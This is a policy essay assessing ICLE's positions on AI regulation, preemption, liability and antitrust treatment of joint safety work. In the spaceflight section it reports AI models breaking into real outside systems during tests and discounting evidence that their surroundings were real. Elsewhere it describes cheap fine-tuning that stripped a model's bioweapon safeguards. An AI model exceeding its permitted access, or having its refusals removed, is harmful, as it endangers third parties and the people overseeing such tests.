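The October 2025 filing does not discuss catastrophic harm. It gives figures for the cost of unneeded rules but not for the loss from delay, so it cannot show that waiting is better for the most dangerous uses of AI. Its case is much stronger for hiring software or medical devices, where a year's delay would do limited damage and courts can compensate most victims.

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) start from the same uncertainty. They agree that governments have often regulated new technologies badly and that some safety measures hold back innovation. But they argue that security and innovation only sometimes conflict, and they look for policies that avoid the trade-off. A duty to report accidents is arguably one such policy, since it imposes little burden and produces the information ICLE wants to wait for.

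### The spaceflight precedent and the 2026 break-ins

Fruits, Sperry and Stout cite commercial spaceflight as proof that holding off on rules works. A 2004 law stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing safety rules to protect people on board private spacecraft. Companies had to inform passengers in writing of the risks and get their consent. The FAA still licensed launches, investigated accidents and protected the public on the ground, and injured people could still sue. The three scholars credit this arrangement with a thriving industry of reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers. The link is doubtful, because most commercial launches carry satellites or cargo, and a ban on passenger-safety rules doesn't affect those.

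The filing says that the law blocked such rules until 2023 and that the FAA now has enough flight data to write them. But the original pause was for eight years, as ICLE's own March 2025 comments note, and later extensions moved its end to 2023. In 2024 Congress extended it again, to January 2028, which the filing does not mention. These extensions have turned an eight-year pause into one of 23 years. Companies that benefit from a pause have a strong incentive to ask for extensions, so forbearance can be as hard to end as the rules that Hurwitz and Manne complain about.

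The law did allow the FAA to act earlier by restricting a design feature or practice that had killed or badly injured someone on board, or had contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. AI has since had serious incidents too. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI had a similar incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) describes a November forum where legal scholars debated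 the government's response.

Nobody is known to have died in these break-ins, but the spaceflight law also covered near misses. A similar law for AI would probably let an agency regulate the practice that caused the break-ins, such as by requiring developers to run hacking tests without internet access. It would not justify requiring a licence for every chatbot, and on that point the precedent supports ICLE.

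The spaceflight law is a precedent for stricter rules on harm to outsiders than ICLE wants. Congress postponed safety rules only for passengers, who knew the risks and had agreed to them. To protect everyone else, the FAA kept its power to license launches in advance. Hugging Face was in the position of an outsider, because it had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. If Congress took the same approach to AI, developers would need a licence for activities that endanger third parties. ICLE has opposed general licensing since 2023.

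The FAA could also learn from accidents because it had the power to investigate them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how incomplete the information on AI is. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but did not report another in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software repository. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. In 2024 Stout suggested public databases of AI incidents and standard reports on how systems perform. The October 2025 recommendations would require monitoring in trials and waivers, but would place no general duty on developers to report accidents. Without such a duty, officials may learn little even if they wait for years.

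Stout's latest known statement on AI regulation is ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2 June 2026), which came out before Anthropic's disclosures. In it, he praised a new executive order for rejecting mandatory licences and keeping pre-release review voluntary, but warned that the review could still become a licensing system in practice and favour established companies. By early December, no statement by Stout or his co-authors on AI rules from July 2026 or later had been found, nor any on the break-ins, though they may have commented elsewhere.

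### Should federal law displace state laws?

The October filing asks Congress to bar states from regulating how developers design, train and test AI models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety. The filing mainly argues that one state can set rules for the others. For example, California requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. No developer can sensibly train a separate model for each state, so California's rule in effect applies everywhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California restrict the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, but farmers could keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there. Fruits, Sperry and Stout point out that the developer of an open model can do neither, because anyone in California can download the model.

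This argument is persuasive for the training of large models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that conflicting state laws usually justify preemption only if the industry also forms a truly national market in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Model training seems to meet that test. But Carnegie also finds that Congress does not typically displace state law without putting a federal rule in its place. ICLE responds that the FTC and other agencies would still police proven harms, and that specialised agencies could set performance standards in their own fields. But none of these agencies is responsible for the development of general-purpose models, so preemption would remove the states' rules on training and testing and leave nothing equivalent.

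ICLE's model for preemption is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. LawAI accepts the act as evidence that preemption without new regulation is not always bad. But Congress had seen forty years of federal control of fares and routes when it passed the act, and it left the FAA in charge of safety. ICLE's whole case for waiting on AI rules is that nobody yet knows enough to write them.

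ICLE wants AI legislation to use language "similarly broad" to the airline law's, but that could also stop states from applying their general consumer-protection laws, which ICLE says they should keep. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the airline law prevented states from using such laws against misleading fare advertisements. Congress could avoid the problem with a clearly worded exception.

The filing's evidence on costs is weaker than its argument about training. It states that the cost of premature regulation "is not speculative", but supports this with a 2022 forecast by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation that differing state privacy laws, not AI laws, would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. The filing also counts more than 1,100 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, though most bills never become law. Its example of a company facing conflicting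 rules is a seller of hiring software that must satisfy New York City, Colorado and California. But New York City's law and California's employment rules mainly govern how employers use such software, and the preemption ICLE proposes is aimed at how developers build it, so much of the seller's burden would remain.

The filing also says that safety protocols, disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety", but cites no study. Elsewhere it proposes protecting companies from enforcement if they follow approved testing and monitoring practices, which makes sense only if such practices do some good.

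Colorado's law, ICLE's leading example of a burdensome state rule, never took effect in its original form. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case, and a court soon blocked enforcement. State lawmakers moved to replace the law with a narrower one. This supports ICLE's view that the law was badly drafted. It also shows that courts and a state legislature can correct a mistake before Congress acts, which makes the patchwork less permanent than the filing suggests.

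Critics fear that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them. When House Republicans considered adding preemption to a defence bill, Alvarez (2025) argued against it in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. ICLE's proposal is narrower than that ban because it leaves general state laws alone. It would still work much better if Congress paired it with federal safety standards, and the transparency standards in ICLE's March 2025 comments would have been a start.

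### Is liability enough?

If governments don't set rules in advance, the threat of lawsuits has to make developers careful. In June 2023 ICLE suggested that the government examine strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. That would be tougher on developers than many state bills, but the October 2025 filing does not discuss it.

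Liability is known to work poorly when victims cannot identify the culprit or when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, and AI-assisted hacking can combine both problems. Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026) reports a further complication from the economist Joshua Gans, who models an AI company that sells the same service to ordinary users, attackers and defenders. In his model, liability raises the price for all of them. Attackers and defenders then both spend less, and attacks succeed as often as before, so society saves resources. But the higher price also drives away some productive users, and victims who expect compensation defend themselves less, so full liability is not always best. Gans also finds that where competition is strong and guardrails leave productive uses intact, society does best if every company adopts guardrails. A common rule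 can require this directly, while lawsuits achieve it only if each company expects to pay enough.

ICLE also answers that companies have their own reasons to fix dangerous products. Stout cites Google, which quickly switched off Gemini's image generator in February 2024 after it produced historically false pictures. Google's share price then fell, which Stout counts as a further incentive to get such products right. Anthropic's publication of its own break-ins also suggests that reputation matters to developers. But Google's customers could see the faulty pictures and go elsewhere, whereas the owner of a hacked system may not be the developer's customer and may never learn whose model broke in.

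## Do ICLE's academic affiliates agree with its staff?

The affiliates who write about AI disagree among themselves, most sharply over whether existing law is enough. Being an ICLE affiliate does not commit a scholar to the staff's filings. Outside scholars can sign on to an ICLE position they support, as 25 academics, former judges and other experts did in November 2022, when they signed a letter with ICLE and others about patent licensing.

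Some affiliates have technical training that ICLE's AI policy staff lack. One listed affiliate, Dean Alderucci, has a doctorate in machine learning and public policy and is on leave from Carnegie Mellon to advise a US House committee on AI.

### Regulating AI as a whole

Of the affiliates, Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, holds the views furthest from the staff's. He works on contracts and law and economics, and he co-founded the Center for Law & AI Risk. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, not only in its particular applications.

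Under an application-by-application approach, employment law covers hiring software, medical regulators cover diagnostic tools, and nobody is responsible for the general-purpose model underneath both. ICLE's staff mostly accept that gap until someone shows a harm that existing law misses. Arbel thinks existing law is already inadequate. He sees risks from bias today to possible threats to human survival, and attributes them mainly to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want. He favours precaution because AI can also improve quickly and in unexpected ways.

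In a short version of the article, Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Participants asked a language model from Meta how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it, and the model refused. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training the model. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, and the model complied.

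When the researchers removed the safeguards, there was no medical or hiring product for a specialised regulator to inspect. Criminal law would punish someone who released the virus, as it punishes the burglar in the staff's camera example, but too late to stop an epidemic. The experiment does not show that the model's answers would let a novice produce a virus, so it is better evidence that safeguards are weak than that the danger is large.

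Arbel and colleagues want legislation and litigation to provide oversight before harm occurs, and they think earlier treaties show that international cooperation is feasible. The staff's complaint about "regulatory overaggregation" applies to this proposal, since a law for all AI would also cover a shop's recommendation software. But a law limited to the most capable general-purpose models would avoid most of that problem.

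Arbel and the staff share a discipline that accepts the limits of lawsuits as a deterrent, so they probably disagree less about method than about how likely a catastrophe is and how much warning governments would get. The staff's policy of strategic forbearance relies on officials learning from small accidents, which they can do if serious dangers appear gradually, but Arbel's approach is safer if the first serious accident could be enormous.

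### Antitrust and copyright

Jonathan Barnett, an affiliate at the University of Southern California, agrees with the staff about antitrust. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) compares competition agencies to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. The agencies fear that platforms will use investments to extend their power into AI. This fear rests on the theory of monopoly leverage, which Barnett says antitrust scholars accept only in particular circumstances.

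The usual criticism of the theory is that a monopolist gains nothing by making its customers buy a second product from it. Suppose customers will pay $100 for cloud computing and an AI model together, and competing developers sell models for $20. A company with a cloud monopoly can already charge $80 for the cloud. If it makes customers buy its own model for $50, they will pay only $50 for the cloud, so it still receives $100 in total. The criticism fails when the second product might replace the first, because the monopolist then has a reason to control the second product. Barnett cites reports that OpenAI threatens Google's search business. That threat is evidence of competition, but it also gives Google such a reason.

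Barnett concentrates on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which was not among the three deals that ICLE's staff examined in 2024. He sees a division of labour in which the platform supplies money and computing and the developer supplies the invention. He adds that developers typically work with several platforms. This partly answers the worry about dependence, because a developer with two suppliers can resist pressure from either. Having several suppliers is less help to a startup too small to bargain with any of them.

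His historical evidence is mixed. Nokia and BlackBerry did lose the phone market within a few years of the iPhone's launch. He also cites Facebook, which 71% of American teenagers used in 2014–15 and 32% in 2022. But in the same survey, use of Instagram, which Meta also owns, rose from 52% to 62%.

Barnett disagrees with many AI developers about copyright. He thinks the more likely market failure in AI is developers' large-scale copying of protected books, music and pictures without permission. If developers can use these works without paying, investors have less reason to finance expensive new ones. He wants courts or legislatures to restore strong property rights, and he expects ways of paying creators to develop in the market, as they have after earlier changes in technology.

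Developers reply that it is impractical to negotiate with every copyright owner. Barnett points to licences that large owners have already sold to AI companies and to new tools for tracking whose work a model has used. The licences show that a developer can license a publisher's catalogue, but not that it can find and pay millions of individual authors. Stronger copyright would also cost a startup more, relative to its means, than OpenAI. ICLE's staff make the same objection to requiring AI companies to be licensed.

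Stout and his co-signatories cited the Sony video-recorder case in June 2023. That decision protects the maker of a tool with lawful uses, but it does not settle whether a company may itself copy works to build the tool, which is what Barnett objects to. Stout could therefore defend the decision and still think that developers should pay for training data. Enforcing copyright against AI developers also fits the staff's general approach, because copyright is existing law.

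In comments to the antitrust agencies in 2026, ICLE asked for a safe harbor, a category of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge, for competitors that pool training data. The pool would have to be run by an independent third party, use aggregated or anonymised data, exclude current business information, and let others join on equal terms. The requirement to aggregate or anonymise suits customer records better than novels, which lose their value as training material when aggregated. ICLE also argues that startups may need such pools to reach "the scale necessary to compete with incumbents". That argument is hard to reconcile with its scholars' earlier claim that data rarely protects large companies from competition.

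### Liability for what chatbots say

Jane and Derek Bambauer, ICLE affiliates at the University of Florida, both start from existing law when they write about harmful chatbot output. In *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), Jane Bambauer asks when an AI company owes a duty of care to people harmed by false information. American courts have usually been reluctant to make publishers pay for honest errors in books, partly to protect free speech, and she examines how far that reasoning extends to AI.

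In *Authorbots* (2023), Derek Bambauer and the computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu argue that Section 230 will often protect companies that build or host chatbots from claims such as defamation, and that this is generally a good result. Section 230 shields online services from liability for content that other people provide, so the difficult question is whether a chatbot's answer counts as someone else's content when the user's prompt and other people's writing both shape it. If they are right, some victims will have no claim against the developer. ICLE's staff rely on existing law to deter careless companies, but Section 230 may remove that deterrent in these cases.

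Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* is closer to the staff's position. He argues that general legal principles work better for new technology than statutes written for each invention. ICLE's fellows discussed the paper at a meeting, but it is unconfirmed whether he is an affiliate.

The work of four professors who have written about AI shows that being listed as an ICLE affiliate is a poor guide to a scholar's views on regulation, but four are too few to show what most affiliates think.

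### Cooperation between AI developers on safety

Antitrust law can discourage competitors from working together on safety. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without weighing any justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, by examining their actual effects on competition. In 2000, the federal antitrust agencies issued guidelines on which collaborations they were unlikely to challenge, including most of those whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026.

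ICLE argues in its comments that legal uncertainty stops useful projects before they begin. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety in 2025, but only models that were already public. ICLE cites Nicholas Felstead's suggestion in Lawfare in March 2026 that antitrust worries may keep companies from testing unreleased models together. Its other example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about rivals that copy their models' abilities. The companies reportedly do not know how much they can legally share.

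The American Antitrust Institute disputes the premise, pointing out that useful collaborations are common across the economy and that enforcement against them is rare (AAI 2026). This is a fair reply about business in general, but counting existing collaborations cannot show which ones companies abandoned. ICLE's evidence also has a weakness, because it depends partly on what the companies say about themselves, and they benefit from looser rules.

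ICLE's remedies also fit its examples badly. It wants to restore the 20% market-share threshold and allow 25% for joint research. OpenAI and Google each report more than a billion users, so a joint research project between them would almost certainly exceed either limit. A separate safe harbor for technical information about cyberattacks would have no market-share limit and could cover some of what the Forum does. ICLE also asks for favourable treatment of "safety" standards, but it is referring to workplace safety.

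*Rethinking Competitor Collaboration in the AI Era*, published on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market in April 2026, goes further and argues that collaboration to improve safety usually promotes competition. ICLE's extract doesn't name the writer, who may be Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC who contributes to the blog but works at the Mercatus Center. Abbott (2026) made closely matching points under his own name that month in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. He would let developers agree on testing methods, categories for reporting accidents and ways to stop models from producing dangerous content, provided that safety is not a pretext for a cartel.

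Abbott's list is in tension with the October 2025 filing in which ICLE's staff dismissed safety protocols and audits as having little to do with safety. Although the staff were opposing compulsory measures and Abbott is defending voluntary ones, neither kind is much use if the tests don't work.

One affiliate's comment to the agencies is more cautious. *The Fine Line Between Collaboration and Collusion* estimates that about a third of cartel cases have arisen from the activities of trade associations, and asks that new guidelines directly discuss such associations, which include the Frontier Model Forum.

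Cooperation can also harm companies outside the group. Madhavi Singh warns that Project Glasswing, an exclusive consortium in which Anthropic uses its Claude Mythos model to find and fix security flaws, could break antitrust law. ICLE's proposed safe harbor for cybersecurity does not require open access, as its safe harbor for training data does, so a group could share warnings among its members and leave competitors exposed.

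### Should competitors be allowed to agree on a slowdown?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman added that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but argue that an agreement to slow down together gives customers less for their money.

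The argument for antitrust relief is that a company that delays a model to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't, while the public bears much of the risk from a careless release. Economists would call this a market failure, and a common limit could leave everyone better off. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing on one.

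A pause is harder to defend than joint testing because it directly restricts what the companies offer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. ICLE's proposed safe harbors would not protect a pause, since they exclude agreements that courts condemn automatically or that agencies would challenge without detailed market analysis.

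Opponents also doubt the companies' motives, since a slowdown could protect the leaders from challengers. The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). On the anti-monopoly side, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

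Without an exemption, companies can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed project. Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Guidance is probably enough for testing and threat reports.

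ICLE has no known response to the September request, though it may have published one. The request is awkward for the staff's position because it came from companies that say competition makes it hard to be careful alone. One of the Chamber's experts concluded that the government should set rules in advance, a view ICLE has resisted since 2023. Antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp makes a related point in The Monopoly Problem's *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026). He argues that if enforcement after harm worked well enough, it would be hard to explain why so many private bodies set standards in advance for buildings and electrical goods. A public rule would also bind developers that refused to join a private pact, and officials rather than competitors would decide how long the rule lasted.
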